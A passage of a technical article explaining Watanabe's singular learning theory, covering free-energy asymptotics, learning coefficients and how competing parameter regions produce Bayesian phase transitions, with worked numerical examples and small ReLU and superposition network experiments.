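# What Watanabe's singular learning theory predicts about Bayesian phase transitions

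## Computing the free energy of a singular model

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s. It studies statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The standard large-sample formulas fail for these models, and Watanabe's replacements depend on the geometry of the set of best parameters.

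A neural network's error often stays nearly flat for a while during training and then drops suddenly. Developmental interpretability, an AI safety research programme that studies how structure forms in a network during training, uses singular learning theory to explain such drops as phase transitions. But Watanabe's central theorem is about a probability distribution over parameters given a certain amount of data, and it doesn't involve training steps or gradient descent. *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Liam Carroll's introduction to the subject, opens by cautioning that although the core theorems are proved, their meaning for modern deep learning is "still speculative".

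### The posterior and its free energy

Suppose that n data points X₁, …, Xₙ come independently from an unknown true distribution q(x). A model is a family of distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w with d real components. A prior φ(w) expresses how plausible each parameter is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over parameters after n data points:

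p(w | X₁, …, Xₙ) = φ(w) p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) / Zₙ

The normalising constant Zₙ is the integral of the numerator over all parameters. The sample size n is the number of data points the posterior is conditioned on, not the number of training steps.

The log loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(X|w) on a fresh data point, and Lₙ(w) is the average of −log p(X|w) over the sample. Let w₀ be a parameter that minimises L. The excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) is zero at the parameters that minimise L and positive elsewhere. If some parameter reproduces q exactly, statisticians call the truth realisable. K(w) then equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from q.

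The free energy is minus the logarithm of the normalising constant:

Fₙ = −log Zₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, interprets Zₙ as the probability that the model assigns to the whole sample before anyone picks a parameter. A low free energy therefore means that the model and its prior together predicted the data well. The name comes from physics, and Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, matches nLₙ(w) with the energy of a physical system, Zₙ with its partition function and the posterior with its equilibrium state. Restricting the integral for Zₙ to one region of parameter space gives that region's free energy, and the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior.

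### Where the classical formula breaks

For well-behaved models, statisticians have long had an approximation to the free energy, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978:

Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n

Here ŵ is the parameter that best fits the sample. The second term is the negative logarithm of a prior volume. Near a single best parameter, K is approximately quadratic, and the posterior concentrates in a ball with a radius of order 1/√n. The prior volume of that ball is of order n^(−d/2), which gives the term (d/2) log n. Each parameter therefore adds (1/2) log n to the free energy, whatever it does in the model.

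The calculation works only if the bowl curves upwards in every direction. In the realisable case its curvature is the Fisher information matrix, whose determinant appears in the denominator of the Gaussian integral. If the matrix has no inverse, its determinant is zero and the formula divides by zero. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if the map from parameters to distributions is one-to-one and the Fisher matrix is always positive definite, and singular otherwise.

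A network with only two parameters can be singular. An example is a network with one input x, one hidden unit and the output w₁w₂x, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves every prediction unchanged. In the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet points out the same symmetry in networks of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and output zero for negative ones. Murfet considers this symmetry rather boring. If such built-in symmetries were the only source of singularity, they would be a technicality one could mostly ignore.

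The geometry is worse for some true distributions. Suppose the true output is zero, so that the data are pure noise, and the inputs have mean square 2. Then K(w) = w₁²w₂². The best parameters form a cross made up of the two axes, and all the second derivatives of K vanish at its centre. Carroll's post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains why counting only the directions in which K curves corrects the BIC when the surplus parameters are simply free, and why it fails in general. At a point like the centre of the cross, the count is zero even though K is not constant nearby.

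### Watanabe's theorem

Under conditions set out below, Watanabe proved that

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Oₚ(1)

The last symbol stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The real log canonical threshold, or learning coefficient, λ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the BIC penalty. In a singular model whose prior is positive at the best parameters, λ is at most d/2 and often far smaller.

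The first term is the energy, the loss of the best parameter added up over the sample. The λ log n term is an entropy, in the sense that it measures how much room there is for good parameters. To see why, take the factor exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) out of the integral for Zₙ. What remains is roughly the integral of exp(−nK(w)) over the prior. The integrand is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is well above it, so the integral is about V(1/n), where V(ε) denotes the prior volume of parameters with excess loss below ε. As Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows, this volume shrinks in proportion to

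ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε goes to zero. Put ε = 1/n, take minus the logarithm, and the λ and m terms of the theorem appear. A small λ means that the supply of nearly optimal parameters dwindles slowly as the tolerance tightens, and the penalty is correspondingly low.

The value of λ depends on the truth, the model and the prior together. A prior that vanishes at the singular points can remove the advantage altogether. Jeffreys' prior, a classical "objective" choice, vanishes at these points, and Watanabe notes that with this prior λ is at least d/2 in singular models.

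### How to find λ

In small cases one can measure the volume directly. The table uses a flat prior on the interval from −1 to 1, or on the corresponding square.

| K(w) | V(ε) for small ε | λ | m | Penalty at n = 1000 | BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| w⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| w₁² + w₂² | (π/4) ε | 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| w₁²w₂² | ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 6.9 |

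The models in the first and third rows are regular, so λ is half the number of parameters. In the second row, the valley has a flatter bottom, so the single parameter contributes half as much to λ as it would in a regular model. The last row is the two-parameter network above.

Volumes soon become hard to measure near complicated singularities, so Watanabe works with a zeta function, the integral

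ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

The integral converges when the real part of z is positive, and the function extends to the whole complex plane except at its poles, the points where it becomes infinite. All the poles are negative real numbers. The largest is −λ, and its order is m. For w₁²w₂², the integral splits into two identical factors and gives ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)². This function has a double pole at −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

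That integral was easy because K was a product of powers. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, the resolution of singularities, brings every analytic K into this form. It guarantees a change of variables w = g(u), built from finitely many overlapping coordinate patches, such that in each patch

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

while the prior times the volume distortion of the map equals a positive function times |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|. Mathematicians call this form normal crossing. Each coordinate now contributes an integral of u^(2kz+h), which has a pole at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). Since the largest pole decides,

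λ = min (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ)

over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain the minimum in a single patch.

The round bowl w₁² + w₂² shows why the distortion matters. The substitution w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂ turns this sum into the product u₁²(1 + u₂²), whose second factor is positive and so doesn't affect λ. The map stretches areas by |u₁|, so k = 1, h = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the table. Watanabe's 2012 paper works through a harder case, a neural network with three parameters and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Its resolution needs four patches, two of which determine λ. In one of those two, K becomes a²b⁴ times a positive factor and the distortion is |ab²|. The ratio is 2/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so λ = 3/4, half the BIC's coefficient of 3/2.

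Few models allow this calculation by hand. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) still treats the two-parameter case as a research problem and describes the literature on these thresholds as sparse. It defines the global threshold as the smallest of the local thresholds, each computed near a single best parameter. Each local threshold is a local learning coefficient. Conventions differ by a factor of two between papers. For example, *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) halves a threshold to get the local learning coefficient.

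For large networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling. They flatten the posterior by raising its likelihood to the power β = 1/log n, then average nLₙ(w) over the flattened posterior. Watanabe proved that this average equals nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n to leading order. Researchers can also compute the average at two such powers, β₁ and β₂. The difference between the two averages, divided by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂, converges to λ. Neither method requires knowing the true distribution or resolving the singularities.

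### Two models with two parameters

The last two rows of the table have the same number of parameters and the same best loss. At n = 1000, log n is about 6.9 and log log n is about 1.9, so these terms add about 6.9 to the free energy of the bowl and about 1.5 to that of the cross (6.9 / 2 − 1.9).

These figures leave out the bounded remainder, which is not negligible at this sample size. If we replace the noisy sample version of K with K itself, we can compute both integrals in full, and the penalties are about 7.1 and 2.1. The gap shrinks from 5.4 to 5.1. Since the free energy is −log Zₙ, Zₙ is still about 160 times larger for the cross.

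Most of the volume lies away from the singular point at the centre of the cross. In *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning*, David Lin works through the closely related integral of exp(−Nxy) over a square and finds that most of it comes from two long arms beside the axes, outside a small corner of width 1/√N. Away from the centre, K behaves like w² in one variable, so λ is already 1/2 there, and the crossing adds only the log log n term.

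### What the theorem assumes

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) gives a current statement of the hypotheses, which differ little from those in Watanabe's own papers.

The data must be independent draws from one distribution so that the central limit theorem controls the gap between the sample loss and the expected loss.

The parameter set must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, and its boundary must be described by analytic functions. Compactness ensures that a best parameter exists and that finitely many patches suffice. It also keeps the volumes finite. Lin's integral, for example, diverges if the arms extend to infinity.

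Hironaka's theorem applies to analytic functions, so the log-likelihood ratio between w₀ and w must be analytic in w, meaning that it equals its power series near every point. The kink in a ReLU unit violates this condition. The prior must be the product of an analytic function and a smooth positive function.

The least familiar condition, relatively finite variance, requires the mean of f² to be at most a constant times K(w), where f(x, w) = log[p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)] and K(w) is the mean of f. Watanabe's 2022 review explains that the condition is needed because the random part of the sample loss, once rescaled, contains the ratio (K − f)/√K, which becomes 0/0 at the best parameters. Under the condition, f is divisible by √K after the change of variables, so the ratio is defined everywhere and the noise converges to a well-defined Gaussian process, which keeps the remainder bounded.

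The condition holds whenever the truth is realisable or the model is regular. It can fail when neither is true, which is normally the case for a real network on real data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) studies models with several best parameters that make different predictions. Its example fits a single sigmoid curve, σ(ax + b), to a function that rises, stays flat and then falls. The best fits are (a, b) = (5.13, 7.71), which matches the rise, and (−5.13, 7.71), which matches the fall. Any given sample favours one of them by chance, by an amount of order √n, and the posterior concentrates near that one. The expected free energy then gains a term −μ√n, with μ positive, whose magnitude eventually exceeds λ log n.

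### Generalisation error

The theorem also predicts how well Bayesian learning generalises. A Bayesian predicts the next data point by averaging p(x|w) over the posterior, and this average assigns that point probability Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ. The expected log loss on the point is therefore the expected increase in free energy from n to n + 1. Since λ log n grows by about λ/n at each step, in the realisable case the expected generalisation error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the prediction, falls as λ/n.

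At n = 1000, a regular model with two parameters has an expected error of about 0.0010. For the cross, the leading term is 0.0005, and the multiplicity correction that Nagayasu and Watanabe quote, −(m − 1)/(n log n), lowers the estimate to roughly 0.0004.

This benefit comes from averaging over the whole posterior. Watanabe derives a different error for a single parameter that minimises the sample loss, which depends on the largest value the noise takes on the set of best parameters. The noise can reach a high value at more points when that set is large and degenerate, so degeneracy can hurt an estimate that keeps only the best-fitting parameter, even though it helps Bayesian averaging. Gradient descent also ends with one parameter, so Levine describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly applicable to gradient descent.

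## Predicting a phase transition from the free energy

Watanabe's theorem gives a single free energy for the whole parameter space, and only the parameters with the lowest loss determine its leading terms. A phase transition involves at least two regions, usually with different losses. Researchers predict a transition by applying the theorem to each region separately and comparing the resulting free energies.

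### A free energy for each region

Divide parameter space into M regions and write the prior as a sum, φ = φ₁ + ⋯ + φ_M, in which each φₖ is smooth, nonnegative and zero outside region k. The normalising constant Zₙ splits into M integrals in the same way, and region k has the free energy

Fₙ(k) = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φₖ(w) dw

Region k's share of the posterior is exactly exp(−Fₙ(k))/Zₙ. A region whose free energy is 2.3 lower than another's holds ten times as much of the posterior, since log 10 ≈ 2.3.

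Let wₖ be the parameter with the lowest loss in region k, and let λₖ and mₖ be the learning coefficient and multiplicity there. If the theorem's conditions hold within the region, then

Fₙ(k) = nLₙ(wₖ) + λₖ log n − (mₖ − 1) log log n + Oₚ(1)

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) gives this local formula for a ball around a local minimum of the loss and extends it to reinforcement learning, where regret replaces loss. The minimum must be the best point in its ball, because otherwise the loss of a better parameter would enter the formula.

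The total Zₙ is at least as large as its largest term and at most M times as large. The total free energy therefore lies between the smallest regional free energy and that value minus log M, which is only 2.3 for ten regions. This gives

Fₙ ≈ min over k of [nL(wₖ) + λₖ log n]

Watanabe derives this minimum formula in the 2024 review, with a remainder of order log log n. The formula uses the expected loss L(wₖ), but for a particular dataset the sample loss Lₙ(wₖ) replaces it. The difference between the two losses, multiplied by n, is typically of order √n, which is larger than the stated remainder. Noise common to all regions cancels when we compare them, but the rest can move a transition considerably.

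According to the review, the posterior in a classical model narrows around one parameter, which one can read as a gradual gain in confidence. In a singular model, the region that holds most of the posterior "jumps from a neighborhood to another one as sample size increases". Watanabe lists these jumps among three problems that singularities create for AI alignment, because they make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong. The passage does not address training time.

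### The critical sample size

Consider two phases. The simple phase has the higher loss and the smaller learning coefficient, while the complex phase has the lower loss and the larger coefficient. Let ΔL be the loss that the complex phase saves per data point and Δλ the amount by which its learning coefficient is larger. Let Δc be the difference between the remaining terms, complex minus simple. The log odds in favour of the complex phase are

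log odds = nΔL − Δλ log n − Δc

At the critical sample size the log odds are zero. If Δc is also zero, the condition becomes

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

The complex phase's advantage in loss grows in proportion to n, but its extra complexity penalty grows only as log n, so the complex phase eventually has lower free energy than the simple one.

For example, suppose that ΔL = 0.02, Δλ = 2 and Δc = 0. Then the critical sample size satisfies n / log n = 100, so n is about 647.

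| n | Loss saved, nΔL | Penalty, Δλ log n | Odds on the complex phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 1,350:1 against |
| 300 | 6.0 | 11.4 | 220:1 against |
| 508 | 10.2 | 12.5 | 10:1 against |
| 647 | 12.9 | 12.9 | even |
| 781 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 10:1 in favour |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 490:1 in favour |

The simple phase's advantage in free energy is largest at n = 100, which is also where the complex phase starts to predict better. If we restrict Bayesian averaging to one phase, the expected loss on a new data point is roughly L(wₖ) + λₖ/n. The two phases have equal losses when n = Δλ/ΔL, which is 100 here. Between 100 and 647 data points, most of the posterior is therefore in the phase that predicts new data less well. Watanabe notes that, in general, the region with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalisation error.

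The free energies of some pairs of phases never cross. When Δc is zero, the phase with the lower loss has the lower free energy at every sample size if it also has the smaller learning coefficient. The same is true when Δc is zero and Δλ/ΔL is below e ≈ 2.72, because n / log n never falls below e. For larger ratios the equation has a second solution between 1 and e, which we can ignore because a large-sample formula doesn't describe samples of one or two points.

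The constants can create a crossing even when Δλ is zero or negative, if the prior is sufficiently unfavourable to the lower-loss phase. When both phases are regular, a crossing can only arise this way, because each phase has λ = d/2 and the log n terms cancel.

With three or more phases, a transition between two of them may not be visible in the posterior. Suppose the example has a third phase, with λ higher by 1 and loss lower by 0.005 than in the complex phase. The third phase overtakes the complex phase at n ≈ 1,457, so the posterior passes through all three phases in order. If the third phase's loss is lower by 0.02 instead, it overtakes the complex phase at n ≈ 282, when the simple phase still holds nearly all of the posterior. The posterior then moves directly from the simple phase to the third at n ≈ 460, and the complex phase never dominates. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions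 in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) therefore distinguishes a local transition, in which two phases swap places in the ranking, from a global one, in which the top phase changes.

### How sharp the transition is

At finite n, the posterior shares change smoothly rather than in a discontinuous jump. In the example, the odds go from 10:1 against the complex phase to 10:1 in its favour between n ≈ 508 and n ≈ 781. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) classifies such changes as first-order transitions. In physics, two distinct phases coexist at the crossing point of a first-order transition, as in melting.

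Near the critical sample size n*, each extra data point adds ΔL − Δλ/n* to the log odds, or about 0.017 in the example. Dividing 2 log 10 by this rate gives the width of the crossover. As a fraction of n*, the width is approximately

4.6 / [Δλ (log n* − 1)]

In the example, the width is 42%. Raising both Δλ and ΔL tenfold leaves the crossing at 647 but cuts the width to about 4%. Keeping Δλ at 2 and dividing ΔL by 100 moves the crossing to about 117,000 but only cuts the width to 22%. A large change in complexity therefore sharpens the transition much more than a large sample does.

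### Constant terms

The theorem doesn't specify the constant terms, and they matter at these sample sizes. In the example, changing Δc by one unit moves the crossing by about 59 data points.

Part of the constant comes from the prior. If the prior density is ten times lower around the complex phase, Δc is 2.3 and the crossing moves from n = 647 to n = 781. A standard normal prior contributes half the squared length of the parameter vector, so phases with large weights have a higher free energy. Chen and colleagues include this contribution when they predict a transition near n = 600 in a small neural network. They note that the constant and lower-order terms "are not well-understood" and assume that the prior supplies the main part.

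The free energy also depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum. In a regular phase, quadrupling the loss's curvature in one direction adds ½ log 4 ≈ 0.7 to the free energy, which corresponds to about 41 data points in the example.

Multiplicity adds a log log n term that changes so slowly that it resembles a constant. If the complex phase in the example has m = 2 and the simple one has m = 1, this term moves the crossing earlier, from 647 to about 537. It also makes λ hard to estimate from finite samples, because the penalty grows with log n at a rate of λ − (m − 1)/log n. For a phase with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the apparent coefficient is 0.36 at a thousand data points and still only 0.43 at a million. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) describes the same logarithmically slow convergence in a toy model with multiplicity 2.

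### Noise between datasets

The calculations so far use the expected loss, but the sample loss varies between datasets of the same size. Let σ be the standard deviation of the per-point difference in log-likelihood between the best parameters of the two phases. Over n independent points, the total difference has mean nΔL and standard deviation σ√n.

With σ = 0.2 and n = 647, the standard deviation is about 5 units of log odds. The log odds change by 0.017 units per data point, so a dataset one standard deviation from the mean reaches the crossing roughly 300 data points earlier or later. That shift is as large as the whole crossover from 10:1 against to 10:1 in favour.

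The value σ = 0.2 is illustrative, but it is consistent with the rest of the example. If the complex phase reproduces the true distribution and the simple phase is close to it, σ² is approximately 2ΔL, so ΔL = 0.02 gives σ = 0.2. The table applies the same rule to the three cases above.

| ΔL | Δλ | Critical n | Width from 10:1 against to 10:1 in favour | Shift from one standard deviation of noise |
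|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 647 | 273 (42%) | 300 (46%) |
| 0.2 | 20 | 647 | 27 (4%) | 95 (15%) |
| 0.0002 | 2 | 117,000 | 25,000 (22%) | 37,000 (32%) |

Because of noise, the odds at n = 647 in the first case are even only on average. About two thirds of datasets favour one phase or the other by more than 10:1. Averaging the posterior shares over many datasets gives a curve that rises more gradually than the curve for a typical single dataset.

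### What the theorem proves about a crossing

The local expansion is a theorem for each fixed region that satisfies the conditions. The minimum formula follows from it as n goes to infinity, once we replace the expected loss with the sample loss. Neither result implies a crossing at n = 647, because the theorem bounds the remainder in probability without giving the size of the bound or how large n must be for the expansion to be accurate.

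If we fix the phases and let n go to infinity, nΔL eventually exceeds the complexity penalty, the constants and the noise, so the posterior concentrates on the phase with the lowest loss. The limit theorem therefore identifies the final phase, but every crossing happens at some finite n. To study a crossing in the limit of large n, we would need a sequence of problems in which ΔL shrinks roughly as (log n)/n. The theorem applies to one fixed problem and would need strengthening to cover such a sequence.

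Chen and colleagues call this a "fundamental tension" in the account. They say it may not be possible to determine from theory alone whether the formula is valid for a given system and range of n, and they treat this as an empirical question. The crossing equation is best understood as an extrapolation, which is more credible when the predicted n is large and when moderate changes in the constants have little effect on that n.

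### Phases with equal loss

When two phases with the same lowest loss also make the same predictions, their sample losses are identical, so the noise cancels. The phase with the smaller learning coefficient then dominates, as *Programs as Singularities* (2025) explains for different solutions to the same program-synthesis problem. Apart from constant factors, the odds in its favor are n^Δλ, where Δλ is the difference between the learning coefficients. These odds are about 32:1 when Δλ = 1/2 and n = 1,000. If the learning coefficients are also equal, the phase with the larger multiplicity dominates, the ordering that *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses for local thresholds. This advantage grows only as a power of log n, so a multiplicity larger by one gives odds of about 7:1 at n = 1,000.

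The outcome is different when two phases have the same expected loss but make different predictions. Provided that the relatively finite variance condition holds within each phase, Nagayasu and Watanabe prove that

E[Fₙ] = nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1)

The coefficient λ̂ is a weighted average of the phases' learning coefficients. Each phase's weight is the probability that it has the lowest sample loss, so in the limit a smaller λ does not give a phase more weight. For two phases, μ = σ/√(2π), where σ is the standard deviation defined above.

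The complexity penalty can still outweigh the noise for thousands of samples. If σ is again 0.2 and the learning coefficients differ by 2, then, ignoring constants, the simpler phase has the lower free energy in about 99% of datasets at n = 647. That falls to 84% at n ≈ 8,100, where one standard deviation of noise equals the complexity penalty, and to about 56% at n = 1,000,000.

Nagayasu and Watanabe tested their formula on the sigmoid model described earlier, with sample sizes from 100 to 600 and at least 10,000 simulated datasets for each size. The gap between the simulated and theoretical free energies stayed roughly constant as n grew, as expected for an O(1) remainder. The two best fits in that model are mirror images, each with λ = 1, so the simulation supports the √n term but doesn't test the averaging of unequal learning coefficients.

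### Bounds for finite samples

Turning the crossing equation into a guarantee would require explicit upper and lower bounds on each phase's free energy at a given n. Existing work provides some of what is needed.

Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, start with a model already in normal crossing form on the unit cube and replace the sample loss with its expectation. If a parameter is drawn from a prior proportional to a product of powers, −log K is a sum of independent exponential random variables, whose rates are the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) that determine λ and m. From this they prove that the integral lies between C₁(log n)^(m−1)/n^λ and C₂(log n)^(m−1)/n^λ, where C₁ and C₂ don't depend on n, but the theorem doesn't give their values. If C₂ were ten times C₁, the free energy of a phase would be uncertain by 2.3, equivalent to about 136 data points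 in the example.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, observe that Watanabe's bounded remainder provides no explicit control at finite n. They prove a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a Gibbs posterior, which weights parameters by exp(−ωn × sample loss) for some learning rate ω. The average excess loss under this posterior is at most

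A/n × [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C₀]

where A depends on ω and on how variable the losses are. The constant C₀ doesn't depend on n, but the general theorem leaves its value open. In their matrix-completion example, which reconstructs a d₁ × d₂ matrix from two factors with inner dimension H, their estimate of the constant grows roughly as H²(d₁ + d₂). The learning coefficient is at most H(d₁ + d₂)/2, so the constant could outweigh λ log n at realistic sample sizes.

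The theorem also requires ω to be below a threshold. For regression with squared-error loss, predictions between −1 and 1, and Gaussian noise of variance 1, the threshold is about 0.056. The ordinary Bayesian posterior corresponds to ω = 0.5, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The bound gives a sample size by which a phase transition must have happened, because a phase with a substantially higher loss can't hold much of the posterior if the average excess loss is small. If we apply the invented example to this regression problem, with λ = 3 for the complex phase and the learning rate that makes A smallest, and leave out the constants, the crossing equation puts the transition at n ≈ 17,600. The bound, however, doesn't guarantee that the simple phase has lost its majority until n ≈ 270,000. It also gives no lower limit on when the transition occurs, because it doesn't show that the simple phase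 held most of the posterior beforehand.

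## Checking predictions against samples from the posterior

A phase's free energy is hard to measure, but its share of the posterior is easier to estimate. Researchers can estimate it by drawing many parameters from the posterior and counting how many fall in the phase. Liam Carroll did this for small networks while changing the true function, and Chen and colleagues did it while changing the sample size.

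Both used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats minus the log of the posterior density as a landscape, gives a particle a random push, and follows its frictionless motion to a new parameter. Repeated pushes produce a chain of parameters whose long-run distribution is the posterior. Their version, the No-U-Turn sampler, ends each run when the particle starts to turn back. The counts are reliable only if the chains move between phases often enough.

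### Two units that merge into one

Carroll's master's thesis, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, dates from October 2021. In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll writes that the thesis demonstrates first- and second-order transitions in the posterior "by varying the true distribution". Carroll later based a series of posts on the thesis, starting with *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*.

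The networks have two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units and one output:

f(x, w) = c + Σ qᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The inputs are uniform on the square from −1 to 1, and every parameter has a standard normal prior. For each true function, Carroll averaged four trials of 20,000 samples. Multiplying each weight vector wᵢ by |qᵢ| gives an effective weight, which removes the scaling symmetry.

In the first experiment the model has two hidden units, and the true function is

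ReLU(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ − 1/3) + ReLU(−x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ − 1/3)

As θ rises from 0 to π/2, the two true weight vectors rotate towards each other. At π/2 they coincide, the function becomes 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1/3), and one unit is enough to represent it. Carroll tracked a two-unit phase, in which both effective weights have length close to 1, and a one-unit phase, in which one has length close to 2 and the other is close to zero.

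The one-unit phase overtakes the two-unit phase at θ ≈ 1.26, or about 72 degrees. This first-order transition happens before the one-unit phase contains any parameter that reproduces the truth. At θ = π/2, both phases contain such parameters, but the two-unit phase holds very little of the posterior.

An incorrect phase can have more posterior weight than the correct one if it is simpler and almost as accurate. The one-unit function 2 ReLU(x₂ sin θ − 1/3) differs from the truth only near the line where the units switch on, and its mean squared error is cos³θ / (12 sin θ), which is 0.0025 at θ = 1.26. With noise of variance 1, the loss is half the mean squared error, so a thousand data points favour the two-unit phase by at most about 1.25 units of log odds. The one-unit phase uses five parameters instead of nine, and even a modest difference in complexity can outweigh such a small gain in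 accuracy.

Carroll took the critical angle from the samples instead of predicting it from measured free energies, so the experiment supports the direction of the trade-off but doesn't test the formula numerically. The phase boundaries are also fixed, and at intermediate angles many samples fall in neither phase.

The prior may have contributed. Carroll thinks it reasonable that a normal prior centred on zero favours a switched-off unit. At π/2 the highest prior density among the true parameters is the same in both phases, so the effect isn't simply a preference for small weights. But the prior also determines how much the surrounding parameters count. Carroll still found a preference for the switched-off unit under a flatter prior, but the chains could become unstable and return parameters with very high loss, a sign that they had not converged.

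### Reversing three weights

The second experiment uses three units, each with bias −1/3, whose true weight vectors point 120 degrees apart. Carroll multiplies one of these vectors by a factor ϑ between 1 and 3.

At ϑ = 1 the three vectors sum to zero. Because ReLU(u) = ReLU(−u) + u, reversing all three leaves the function unchanged if the biases change too. The reversal switches all three units from off to on in the centre of the square, where their slopes cancel.

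The posterior favours the original configuration at ϑ = 1, even though both are exactly correct, and it never favours the reversed one. For ϑ above 1, the reversed configuration lacks a linear term with slope ϑ − 1, so its loss grows, and it disappears from the samples near ϑ = 2. Carroll classifies this as a second-order transition, which includes phases merging, appearing or disappearing. No two free energies cross, and the reversed phase's share shrinks gradually, so the value of ϑ at which it vanishes depends partly on how many samples one draws.

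Carroll speculates that the two configurations have the same learning coefficient and differ in lower-order terms. In a simpler example, the preference depended on the relative error in the central region, where the weights must cancel. The prior also contributes, because the reversed configuration needs an output bias c of −1 instead of 0, which lowers its prior density by a factor of about 1.6.

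### Learning coefficients for ReLU networks

Watanabe's theorem does not cover these networks, because their loss is not analytic. It fails to be analytic exactly where the first experiment relies on the theorem. In the two-unit configuration at θ = π/2, if the lines where the units switch on are moved in opposite directions by a small distance δ, the loss rises in proportion to |δ|³, which has no power series at zero.

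Carroll's later account therefore uses an upper bound. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, proved that when a ReLU network generates the data and the model is at least as large,

E[Fₙ] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU log n + C

Here S is the entropy of the true distribution. For bounded inputs, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the true network, regardless of how many surplus layers the model has. This gives 9/2 for θ below π/2 and 5/2 at θ = π/2.

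The proof keeps only the part of the integral near parameters that reproduce the truth. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so small parameter changes cause proportionately small output changes. The excess loss is therefore at most quadratic in the parameter change. Discarding the rest of the integral can only raise the free energy, so the argument gives only an upper bound.

The bound gives a coefficient for the whole model and a given true function, not for each phase, so the figures 9/2 and 5/2 cannot by themselves show which phase dominates the posterior at π/2. In this case, we can compare the volumes directly. Near the two-unit configuration, the loss is quadratic in four directions, cubic in two and flat in three, so the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as ε^(4/2 + 2/3) = ε^(8/3). In the one-unit phase, the spare unit can stay off for every input and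 only four directions affect the loss, so the volume shrinks more slowly, as ε². This agrees with Carroll's samples.

Researchers are still working out how far the theory extends to ReLU networks. Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) extends exact calculations from linear networks to three-layer ReLU networks by dividing the inputs into regions according to which units are active. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) compares the loss's curvature with estimated local learning coefficients at several parameters of small ReLU networks. Its theorem requires an analytic loss, and it reports that the ReLU results "do not clearly support the claim".

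### Polygons in a toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues tested a transition in sample size, the kind the crossing equation predicts. Their network compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b contains six biases, so the network has 18 parameters. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced this toy model in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

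Each data point contains one active feature, chosen at random, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each column of W represents one feature as an arrow in the plane. At the critical points that matter here, the tips of equal-length arrows form a regular polygon. The 6-gon represents all six features with arrows of length 1.32. The 5-gon represents five features with arrows of length 1.17 and ignores the sixth. A variant, the 5⁺-gon, outputs a small constant for the ignored feature.

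| Phase | Loss | λ | Half the squared parameter length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

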